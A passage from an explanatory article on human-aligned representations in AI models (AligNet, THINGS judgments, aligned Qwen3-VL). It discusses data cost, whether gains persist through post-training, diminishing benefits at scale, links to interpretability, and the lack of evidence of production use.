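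Collecting data could become expensive if the aim is a generally human-like model, because THINGS covers only everyday objects. E and colleagues acknowledge that its 66 dimensions may not cover the abstractions needed for mathematics or complex geometry. They suggest collecting new judgments, such as on social or moral situations, but expect people and cultures to disagree more about these than about objects.

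A developer can avoid that expense by aligning only the vision encoder, where the existing data applies, but the benefits would then also be limited to vision. In some fields, human similarity may not be desirable at all. Sucholutsky and Griffiths name protein folding and drug design as areas where a model should match the laws of the system it studies rather than people's impressions of it.

### Whether the gain has to persist

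The third condition has the least evidence, because the experiments on erosion studied other kinds of learned structure. A frontier model goes through several rounds of post-training, so an early gain could disappear before release.

A developer could repeat the alignment step at the end of training with little extra compute. If one pass uses 0.1% of the training compute, ten passes use 1%. In the Qwen3-VL experiment, E and colleagues applied alignment as a final step, starting from finished instruction-tuned models.

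A final step also has drawbacks. Because it comes after safety training, it could weaken that training, so the developer would have to repeat the safety tests each time. Customers who fine-tune the released model can still erode the new structure. Much of the expected benefit also comes from human similarity as an inductive bias, which helps a model only while it is learning. A model that gets the structure after it has finished learning will match people's judgments but may not generalize better, which was the reason for adding the structure. Users who train small classifiers on the model's vectors would still benefit.

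### Whether frontier performance holds up

The Max Planck Society says that AligNet models improve consistently and show no loss in performance, but in the study itself, one-shot accuracy did not rise in every case. More importantly, the study's tests use frozen backbones and mostly few labels, whereas a frontier developer has plenty of data and can train every weight.

Prior knowledge helps less as the amount of data grows. In a textbook example, estimating an average from n noisy measurements gives an expected squared error of σ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance. Good prior knowledge worth k measurements reduces that error to σ²/(n + k). If k is 5, the prior reduces the error by 50% when there are 5 measurements, but by only 0.5% when there are 1,000. Human similarity may work in much the same way, since the gLocal transform also helped most when labels were scarce.

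A developer who fine-tunes all the weights may also lose some of the benefit, because fine-tuning distorts a network's representations. Sucholutsky and Griffiths used linear probes partly to avoid this distortion, which makes the original representations harder to judge.

Abundant data should also reduce the harm from a poor inductive bias, as long as the weights can change. A small loss measured on a frozen backbone might therefore disappear in full training, along with the gains. A better starting arrangement could still help frontier models with the many tasks for which users give only a few examples in a prompt. The experiments on frozen backbones don't test this directly, because learning from a prompt doesn't involve changing weights or fitting a classifier.

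A developer might choose human alignment without any gain in accuracy if it made the model easier to understand. Among the six vision transformers that Colin and colleagues compared, how well people could interpret a model's features was unrelated to its performance on any benchmark they examined. An ordinary supervised classifier scored 86 on their test of whether people can predict where a feature appears, while four newer and more general models of the same size class scored between 71 and 80. If better performance doesn't bring interpretable features, developers may need a separate method to get them. Human alignment on broad categories is one candidate, since it was linked with interpretability in the same six models.

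### Use in production models

The published work on these methods covers only research models. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), from Google DeepMind, describes AligNet as a possible way to fix a known weakness and names no product that uses it. Muttenthaler and colleagues ran Gemini models on their Levels test for comparison but did not tune them. Academic researchers in China, not Alibaba, made the aligned versions of Qwen3-VL. Developers could still be using these methods privately, since they don't have to disclose what is in their training data.

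These experiments differ greatly from frontier training in scale and subject matter. AligNet's largest tuned network has about 400 million parameters. Experiments on Qwen3-VL extend the evidence to 30 billion, though only a small part of that model is active at a time. Safety researchers have tested their gradient correction at 671 billion, which shows that a different kind of alignment is possible at that size with little loss of capability. The human judgments concern pictures of objects, while much of the work people want from frontier models involves text, code and long sequences of actions.

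Reinforcement learning is the least explored difference. E and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates sample answers, whereas developers of frontier models also reward them for reaching correct results. In *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, encoders trained with a related method, which uses preferences between answers, produced more accurate outlines of objects than encoders trained by imitation. It is unknown whether rewarding correct answers would preserve, improve or weaken a human-like arrangement of objects in the model's representations.
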